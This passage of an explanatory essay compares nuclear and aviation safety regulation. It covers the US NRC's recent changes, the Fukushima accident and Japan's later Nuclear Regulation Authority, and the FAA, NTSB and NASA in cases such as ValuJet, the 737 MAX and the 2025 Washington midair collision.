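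The White House said in May 2025 that the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners. In June, Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, who said he was given no cause. The law that created the NRC lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned soon afterwards. Nieh, a former NRC resident inspector, joined in December 2025 and became chairman the next month. Commissioners who have seen a colleague dismissed without explanation may hesitate to refuse a licence that the president wants.

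The agency is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "very senior, most experienced folks" had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The AEC's experience in the 1960s suggests that a regulator with too few specialists works more slowly, so if the law forbids delay, the regulator will have to check less.

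In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) explains that designers can now show that a new technology is safe without following detailed requirements written for conventional water-cooled reactors. The NRC began this work under a 2019 law and finished it about 21 months ahead of Congress's deadline. It has also granted TerraPower a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming, the first such commercial permit in decades, and took under 12 months to review an application to extend the life of the Robinson plant.

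The October and November changes bear more directly on the 1974 split. Trump's orders opened the way for the Energy and Defense departments to authorise reactors on federal land, with no direct role for the NRC. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from those departments' demonstration projects when they apply for commercial licences. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so an agency with that job can now approve a reactor and supply much of the evidence for licensing its commercial version.

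Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that some of the data might be classified and that military projects accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still carry out independent reviews and had not lowered any standard. Applicants must also identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Reusing good data is sensible, but noticing when the data don't apply to the commercial plant will take experienced staff.

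A second rule, which applies to cases opened from 3 December, sets deadlines for hearings in which members of the public or other parties challenge a licence. The most complex should finish within 18 months and the simplest within about six. Hearings will begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers. But National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that staff no longer have to disclose a hearing file, and that the rule formally exempts unpublished drafts and some internal communications from disclosure.

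In 1972 the AEC's opponents used internal memos to show that its specialists doubted the cooling rules. Opponents today can still request such memos under the Freedom of Information Act, but because the hearing has a deadline, they may arrive too late to use.

The NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). This committee had doubts about the Lake Erie breeder in 1956, first warned of meltdowns in large reactors, and asked for more study of accidents before Three Mile Island opened.

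## Nuclear power in Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 2012, 38 years after the United States did and a year after the accident at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling and three reactors melted down. Most of the country's reactors stayed shut for years afterwards. By one estimate, the resulting rise in electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

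### A safety agency inside the ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in January 2001, during a general government reorganisation. It combined parts of the energy and science agencies that already regulated reactors, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011). NISA belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, a branch of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI promoted nuclear power, so the regulators and the promoters answered to the same minister.

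The officials who regulated nuclear power and those who promoted it were often the same people at different stages of their careers. A committee the government appointed after the accident described the system in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report. METI recruited most of NISA's administrators and engineers for the whole ministry and moved them to a new post every two or three years. An official who might soon work for the energy agency had a reason not to make enemies there. The rotation also meant that officials left soon after learning the job. NISA did hire some specialists separately, many of them engineers from reactor manufacturers.

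NISA was also responsible for industrial safety, so its leaders had to put aside their nuclear work when a gas water heater or a petrochemical plant caused an accident. Its nuclear safety staff grew from about 140 to 260 over the decade, but a series of accidents and scandals took up most of their time.

### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for the American manufacturer General Electric wrote to the ministry. He reported that TEPCO had falsified records of cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from steam before it reaches the turbine. The next day the ministry telephoned TEPCO and asked it to check its own report. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* lists the letters and meetings that followed over two years. At one point NISA suggested that TEPCO ask General Electric for information, and General Electric replied that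 the man in charge of the dryer had left the company.

In December 2000 officials sent TEPCO documents that included the informant's name and signature, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The newspaper blamed NISA, but NISA did not open until January 2001, so the leak must have come from its predecessor in the same ministry.

NISA made progress when it asked General Electric directly. In May 2002 General Electric told TEPCO there might be 24 more cases. NISA published a list of 29 that August and said none had a serious direct effect on safety. Two weeks later it said six might involve breaches of technical requirements, including cracks in the steel shrouds around the cores of five reactors. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by the summer of 2003 the company had had to close all 17 of its reactors, as Reuters Events' *Tokyo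 Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses* recounts.

The agency said it had needed time to protect the whistle-blower and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which campaigns against nuclear power, quoted this explanation in *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*. The first excuse is hard to believe after the leak, but the second is more plausible because many of the records came from TEPCO's voluntary inspections. TEPCO had also destroyed records and repaired the equipment before NISA could confirm the allegation, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*.

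A regulator outside METI would have faced the same missing records, though it could have gone to General Electric in 2000. The rules also encouraged concealment. They set no standard for how large a crack a working reactor could safely have, so in effect it had to stay as good as new. Falsification also began long before NISA existed. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that TEPCO admitted in 2007 to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002.

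### The tsunami warnings

TEPCO had prepared Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that the water from such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the first four reactors, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and did not build higher defences in the meantime.

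Later that year TEPCO modelled a repeat of the Jogan tsunami of 869 and estimated that it would reach 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the plant's water intake. TEPCO explained the Jogan research to NISA in August and September 2009. Yukinobu Okamura, a government tsunami expert, had already told a panel on nuclear regulation that its failure to consider Jogan was unacceptable. NISA therefore knew for about 18 months before the accident that the design height might be too low, but it did not order TEPCO to raise its defences.

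TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until a meeting on 7 March 2011. An official who attended described the meeting as polite and perfunctory, and said it lasted 40 minutes at most. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant.

TEPCO defended its delay by calling the 2008 calculation hypothetical. The engineering society's standard method did not include such a tsunami off Fukushima, and nobody had settled on a model of the earthquake that would cause it. The company also denied reports that NISA had told it to prepare for a larger tsunami, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If that denial is true, TEPCO did not disobey the regulator, but the regulator looks worse for not having told it to prepare.

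The government's committee found that seismologists were also split over the 2002 warning, and that hardly any had expected an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. TEPCO estimated the chance of a tsunami above the design height at roughly one in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk was not high. For one plant over 40 years, that is a 0.4% chance. But Japan had 17 nuclear plants, and if each had faced the same independent risk, the chance of at least one such tsunami in 40 years would have been almost 7%. A national regulator should have worried about this combined risk, even if TEPCO worried only about the risk to a single plant.

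### Collusion or lack of expertise

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, or NAIIC, the first independent commission it had chartered. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It considered this regulatory capture, because the utilities used their greater knowledge to postpone or weaken new rules. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than ground level at the site could cut off all the plant's electricity.

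The government's committee put more weight on weak skills and mistaken beliefs. In its *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, it blames a "myth of safety", a belief among operators and officials that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Methods for calculating the risk from natural hazards existed only for earthquakes. Checking old reactors against new earthquake guidelines had left NISA little time for anything else. Officials had also put off a follow-up visit by international reviewers until they felt able to answer the criticisms from the previous visit.

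Reviewers with no connection to METI were also too easily satisfied. In October 2010, five months before the accident, a team from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart of the American industry's INPO, gave TEPCO its top mark for progress on safety culture. The team was checking whether TEPCO had acted on earlier advice, and found that it had, for example by writing down its safety principles.

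The two explanations overlap. NISA lacked experts partly because METI kept moving them, so the agency's place in government was one cause of its ignorance. A separate agency with permanent staff would have been more likely to notice the Jogan research and follow it up, but it would still have faced an industry with political connections. In 2001, at least 87% of the executives at nine utilities gave money to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, in amounts so uniform that a former TEPCO director called the payments a corporate donation.

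Whether an order from NISA would have prevented the accident is also disputed. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because a sea wall based on the 2002 warning would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami of 2011. One of the four judges disagreed, arguing that NISA could also have required watertight buildings. Watertight rooms for the electrical equipment would have been far cheaper than a sea wall and would not have depended on predicting the direction of the waves.

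### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet abolished NISA and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The founding act, published in English by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), gives the problems of having one organisation both promote and regulate nuclear energy as one reason for the change. The NRA is an external body of the environment ministry, but its chairman and four commissioners exercise their powers independently of the minister.

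The prime minister appoints the NRA's commissioners for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The prime minister can dismiss a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct, but only after hearing the NRA's opinion and getting both houses' consent again. This is stronger protection than Christopher Hanson had in practice on the American commission. The act also bars employees and officers of nuclear companies from serving as commissioners. For the first appointments, the government also excluded anyone who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*.

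Under the no-return rule, staff of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) may not transfer to a government organisation that promotes nuclear energy. The Diet allowed exceptions for the first five years if there were unavoidable grounds, according to the NRA's translation of the act. The rule means that officials cannot hope to be rewarded for leniency with a good job at one of the promoting organisations. It also makes the NRA a less attractive employer, because young officials who join give up part of a normal career. The act is meant to compensate for this with better pay for qualified specialists, training and chances to study abroad.

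A separate law on reactors, which the Diet strengthened at the same time, lets the NRA deny a licence and make existing reactors meet new standards. Before 2012, regulators relied mainly on persuading the owners of old reactors to improve them.

### The refusal at Tsuruga and the limits of independence

The best evidence of the NRA's independence is its refusal to let the second reactor at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, restart. The reactor's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, applied to restart it in 2015. NRA staff later discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, and the NRA suspended the review. On 13 November 2024 it rejected the application because the company could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building. This was the first refusal under the new standards, and it was expensive for the other utilities, which own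 and fund the company.

The rewritten data made this refusal easier to defend than one based only on a difference of scientific opinion. The company was also free to do more surveys and apply again. But the NRA has been strict with more powerful companies too. From April 2021 to December 2023, it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In January 2026, it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data to make the hazard look smaller. An outsider had tipped off the NRA in 2025.

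The no-return rule does not stop METI officials from moving to the NRA, and in 2022 former METI officials held the top three posts in its secretariat for the first time. Companies also lend staff to the NRA. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) found people from regulated firms and their subcontractors in the licensing departments and regional offices. They are not allowed to work on matters involving their own employer, and CNIC accepts that they are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees. Still, someone who will soon return to a utility may not want to set a strict precedent in a competitor's case.

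The government can also change the laws that set the regulator's powers. In 2023 the Diet moved the rule limiting a reactor's operating life from the NRA's law to one that METI administers, and let owners exclude years of shutdown from the 60-year maximum. The NRA's commissioners approved the related safety rules four to one. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said neither new science nor safety justified the change. The NRA still inspects ageing reactors and can stop an unsafe one, but METI now decides how long the rest may run.

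### The cost of caution

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. Their owners have since decided to scrap 21, including all ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. In January 2026, Unit 6 at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant became the 15th reactor to restart under the new standards.

The NRA expected a review to take about two years. It approved the first two reactors, at Sendai in the south, in 14 months, but Shimane 2 took nearly eight years and Tomari 3 took 12. Arguments over earthquakes and faults caused much of the delay, and some utilities had to redo their studies several times. Other institutions also delayed restarts. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 passed its main safety review in 2017 but did not restart for another eight years. The ban on moving fuel accounts for less than three of those years, and the local governor did not give his consent until November 2025. Courts have stopped other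 reactors.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi tried to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Utilities had replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more where the local utility had depended more on nuclear power, so the economists could compare regions. They first estimated how much less electricity households used as prices rose, and then whether deaths in cold weather increased more where prices had risen more.

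One study attributed about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices in 21 large cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. If prices had the same effect in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,500. For the accident itself, the study counted about 1,200 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from cancer.

The extrapolation is uncertain, because many rural households heat with kerosene. Comparing regions controls for national changes, such as the price of imported gas, but not for local ones. The government and utilities asked people to save electricity, sometimes most urgently in the regions that had lost the most nuclear power, so some people may have turned down the heating for that reason and not because of the price. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

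It would be fairer to compare the deaths from the shutdown with those from accidents it might have prevented, rather than with those from the accident that had already happened. By the study's figures, the shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year, so it would have had to prevent an accident like Fukushima roughly every 15 months to save lives overall. Fukushima Prefecture has since counted more than 2,300 deaths related to the disaster, which would lengthen the interval to about two years. Even if the study overstates the deaths from higher prices tenfold, the interval is only about 20 years. This comparison leaves out lost homes and the possibility of a worse accident, but it is a strong argument against closing every reactor at once.

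It is a weaker argument against the NRA. Japan's last working reactor shut down in May 2012, four months before the NRA opened, because politicians and local governments would not let reactors restart after routine inspections. The NRA received its first applications under the new standards in July 2013 and approved the first two reactors in September 2014, near the end of the study period. The NRA is more responsible for the slow reviews after that, which the study does not cover. The government could also have reduced the harm by helping people pay for heating, which the NRA had no power to do.

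## Civil aviation in the United States

The United States has never completely separated the regulation of aviation from its promotion, as both it and Japan eventually did for nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, runs air traffic control, and still has a legal duty to encourage aviation. Two other public bodies make up for some of its conflicts of interest. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the space agency NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes, but neither can order an airline to do anything.

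American airlines became very safe under this arrangement. But it did not prevent two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia, or a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67.

### The duty to promote aviation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA a dual mandate. According to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, a short account by a former FAA inspector, the agency had to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its safety and its development, and to encourage civil aviation generally. The wording lasted 38 years. On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent oxygen generators without their safety caps to be loaded in the hold. These generators can get hot enough to start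 a fire.

ValuJet was a low-cost airline that had grown very fast. In February 1996, FAA staff drafted a memo suggesting that the agency consider recertifying the airline, but senior officials said they did not see it until after the crash. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña at first assured the public that ValuJet was safe. Five weeks after the crash, the FAA grounded the airline. Critics said the agency could not protect passengers while promoting the industry, and Peña asked Congress to re-examine this dual mandate.

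Congress amended the law that October in a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", though the heading overstated the change. The amendment made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce, deleted a reference to developing air commerce, and shortened "promoting, encouraging" to "encouraging". But the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aviation, and the heading of the section on that duty still begins with the word "Promotion". In their joint report, the congressional negotiators said they wanted to address "any public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

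In 1998, after the ValuJet crash, the FAA required airlines to fit smoke detectors and fire suppression in the kind of cargo hold where the fire had started, and it began a new system for inspecting airlines according to risk. It would probably have made both changes even if Congress had not changed the wording of its mandate, because the crash had exposed the faults.

The FAA could still be too close to an airline after Congress ranked safety first. In 2008, twelve years later, two FAA inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 planes that were overdue for crack inspections. The inspectors had to go outside the agency to get their complaint taken seriously. At the time, the FAA was running a programme that treated the airlines it regulated as customers.

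### An investigator without power

The Commerce Department began investigating American air accidents in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1967 Congress gave the job to the new NTSB, but placed the board in the Department of Transportation alongside the FAA. Lush and Hinton explain in *National Transportation Safety Board* that the department handled the board's money and administration. The board often had to investigate the FAA, which meant criticising another agency in the department that supplied its funds.

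The board's early dealings with the FAA also showed that it could do little about a hazard it had found. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board urged the FAA to require a better lock and vents in the cabin floor. The FAA's administrator instead accepted a promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to fix the doors voluntarily. In March 1974 the cargo door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

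Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act later that year, and it took effect in 1975. The board became a separate agency with its own budget. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.

Congress did not give the National Transportation Safety Board power to regulate. Its staff investigate accidents with help from the FAA, the airline, the manufacturer and other "parties", who lend experts because they know the equipment best. The parties may submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board's members then vote on the findings in public. At the meeting on the Washington collision, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said it was the first time that members and staff had met to discuss the draft (Homendy (2026)). Holding this discussion in public makes it hard to remove an embarrassing finding quietly.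 Courts can't admit the board's report as evidence in claims for damages, which gives the parties slightly less reason to dispute its wording.

The board addresses its recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. When a recommendation goes to the FAA, the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board publishes the exchange. By the board's own count, recipients have acted on more than four in five of its recommendations.

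After a fire in the hold of an airliner in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require fire detection and suppression systems in similar holds. The FAA declined because it thought the benefits did not justify the cost. The NTSB later named the FAA's failure to require these systems as one of the causes of the ValuJet crash.

The FAA, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, has to consider what each rule costs. If it had adopted every one of the board's recommendations for fifty years, tickets would cost more, and some travellers would have driven instead, which is more dangerous. Separating investigation from rulemaking still has a clear advantage, because investigators would find it harder to blame the rules for an accident if they had written them or would have to pay for new ones.

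### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The director of the NASA programme traces the programme's origin to this crash (Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

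The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. By August the FAA had drafted an agreement for NASA to act as intermediary, according to FLYING Magazine. NASA received and analysed the reports from 15 April 1976, as the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) announced. The FAA paid for the system. NASA suited the role because it had aviation expertise but no power to punish anyone.

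Under the current version of the circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone can report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. The reporter gives a name and telephone number on a separate strip, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. The analysts then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details from the record. NASA publishes the anonymous reports and sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

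If the FAA later learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent the report within 10 days and the violation was unintentional. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or mistakes that reveal a lack of competence, and it doesn't apply to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

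The FAA gives up little under this arrangement. It forgoes penalties for honest mistakes, many of which it would never have discovered, and gets information about why people make them. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*. The number doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report and some do so mainly for the protection.

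NASA can't make anyone act on a report. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American captain used NASA's reporting system to complain that the plane's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient", but no regulator grounded the plane because of the complaint.

The 1996 law that changed the FAA's mandate also let the agency keep voluntarily supplied safety information secret if publishing it would discourage people from providing more. Airlines have since shared large amounts of flight data with the FAA under this protection. Outsiders therefore know less about hazards reported to the FAA than about those reported to NASA.

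### The safety team and the accident record

In February 1997 a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. Its members study accidents, and more recently flight data, to work out what sequence of failures led to each accident. They then estimate how much each possible remedy would reduce risk and what it would cost, and agree on which ones to adopt. Most of the team's measures are voluntary, and unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, the team does not inspect or grade anyone.

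The FAA says the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes this partly to the team's work and partly to new aircraft, regulations and other activities. After a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash for almost 16 years, during which they carried more than ten billion passengers. Two passengers died in separate accidents in that period, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

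In the 1990s American airlines had about one crash a year that killed 20 or more people. They later went 16 years without one, which luck can't explain. If crashes had continued to happen at random at the earlier rate, the chance of that would have been about one in nine million.

Credit is much harder to assign. One of the most successful changes was a device that compares a plane's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots if they are about to fly into a mountain. Four groups contributed to its adoption, and nobody can say how many of the lives it saved are due to each. A manufacturer developed it, airlines began fitting it after a 1995 crash in Colombia, the safety team encouraged its use, and the FAA made it compulsory for airliners by 2005.

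Flying also became safer in most other countries, and the improvement began long before the team existed. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death had fallen from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–17. Better engines, simulators and navigation must account for much of this. The team may have sped up the trend, and it at least gave competing companies a routine way to act on each other's near misses.

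### How Boeing's employees checked Boeing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates some of the checking. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to the FAA on that work. Under a 2005 rule, it began authorising whole units inside the companies. Boeing chose the members of its unit, and they reported to Boeing managers. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

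The practical case for delegation is strong. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself, at a cost of $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also understood its aircraft better than government engineers could. Aviation's safety record had improved for decades under some form of delegation. Congress pressed the FAA to delegate further in a law that President Donald Trump signed on 5 October 2018.

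Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 24 days later, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both planes were 737 MAXs. In each, a false sensor reading had caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's large engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. The first version worked only at high speed, and only when two kinds of measurement both showed an unusual manoeuvre. It could move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees each time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed one of the two conditions, so a single faulty sensor measuring the angle of the airflow could trigger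 it.

### What the FAA didn't know

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to present it outside the company as an extension of an existing system. One of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

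In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who decided on training agreed, without knowing that Boeing was making the system much more powerful. Some FAA engineers received information about the expanded version, but it did not reach those officials. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

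In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but nobody reported it to the agency. In 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert that should warn pilots when the two airflow sensors disagree did not work on most MAX aircraft. It put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

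Most of this comes from a September 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient", and described conflicted loyalties in the delegated unit. In a 2016 survey of the unit's members, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

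However, missing information does not explain all of the FAA's mistakes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, apparently because it expected the fix soon and thought that pilots who knew about the problem could cope. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. The committee also found two cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected, one over the MAX's rudder cables and one over the 787's lightning protection.

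In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been more favourable, finding that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was a sound system. Boeing and the FAA also said that the MAX had met the regulations. The House staff replied that this was a reason to change the rules, since an aircraft could comply with them and still be unsafe. That seems right, but it makes the dual mandate a poor explanation for the crashes, because a regulator with only a safety mandate and 45 people would also have depended on what Boeing chose to tell it.

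### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before delegating the approval of a critical new design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

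The FAA must also approve each member of a company's delegated unit and assign its own advisers to work with them. The law makes it illegal for supervisors to pressure members of the unit, and it protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. The company still employs and pays the people who check compliance.

The law required an expert panel to review Boeing's unit. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. It also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

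A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal effectively with recurring faults at the factory. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, shortly after letting Boeing resume signing some of the airworthiness certificates for new MAXs, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019.

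### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. This time the FAA had much of the information it needed to prevent the accident.

The FAA had drawn a helicopter route under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. Recorded data include 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. *NTSB investigators say DCA midair collision followed years of ignored warnings* (Fields, Funk and White, 2026) describes board members as deeply troubled by how long the problem had gone on.

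The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the position of the helicopter route first among the probable causes, along with the FAA's failure to review its routes and act on earlier recommendations. It also blames the air traffic system for trying to keep traffic moving by relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It faults the Army as well, because the helicopter crew failed to keep clear of the jet and flew too high, and the Army had not made sure that pilots understood the altimeter errors that led them to do so. One controller was handling both helicopters and planes, and the workload affected the tower's performance.

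The FAA both operated the air traffic system and regulated its safety. Canada, Britain and some other countries have separate organisations for the two jobs, but a proposal to separate them in the United States failed in Congress in 2017 and 2018. Separation might have made it easier for somebody to insist on moving the route, but it would not have removed the pressure for more flights. Some of that pressure came from Congress, which added ten daily flights at the airport in May 2024 despite warnings from local senators that it was already too busy. The board listed an unsustainable rate of arrivals as one of the contributing factors.

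The board made 50 recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. One would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The FAA already requires such aircraft to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their own position, but the Army helicopter was flying with its broadcasts off. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the board had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA had not required it.

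The FAA acted faster around the airport. Controllers there may no longer rely solely on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and planes apart (The Straits Times, *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). But in July NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the serious safety gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

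After the House and Senate passed competing bills, their negotiators announced an agreement on 17 November to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. According to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026), they had not settled the rules for military aircraft but hoped to pass a final bill by the end of the year. Even then, the law would come 18 years after the first recommendation.

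### A board the president can dismiss

The NTSB reached its findings on the collision with three members present instead of five. Trump had dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in 2025, before Brown's term ended. By law, a president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Brown sued, claiming that Trump had no such cause and had discriminated against him because he was black.

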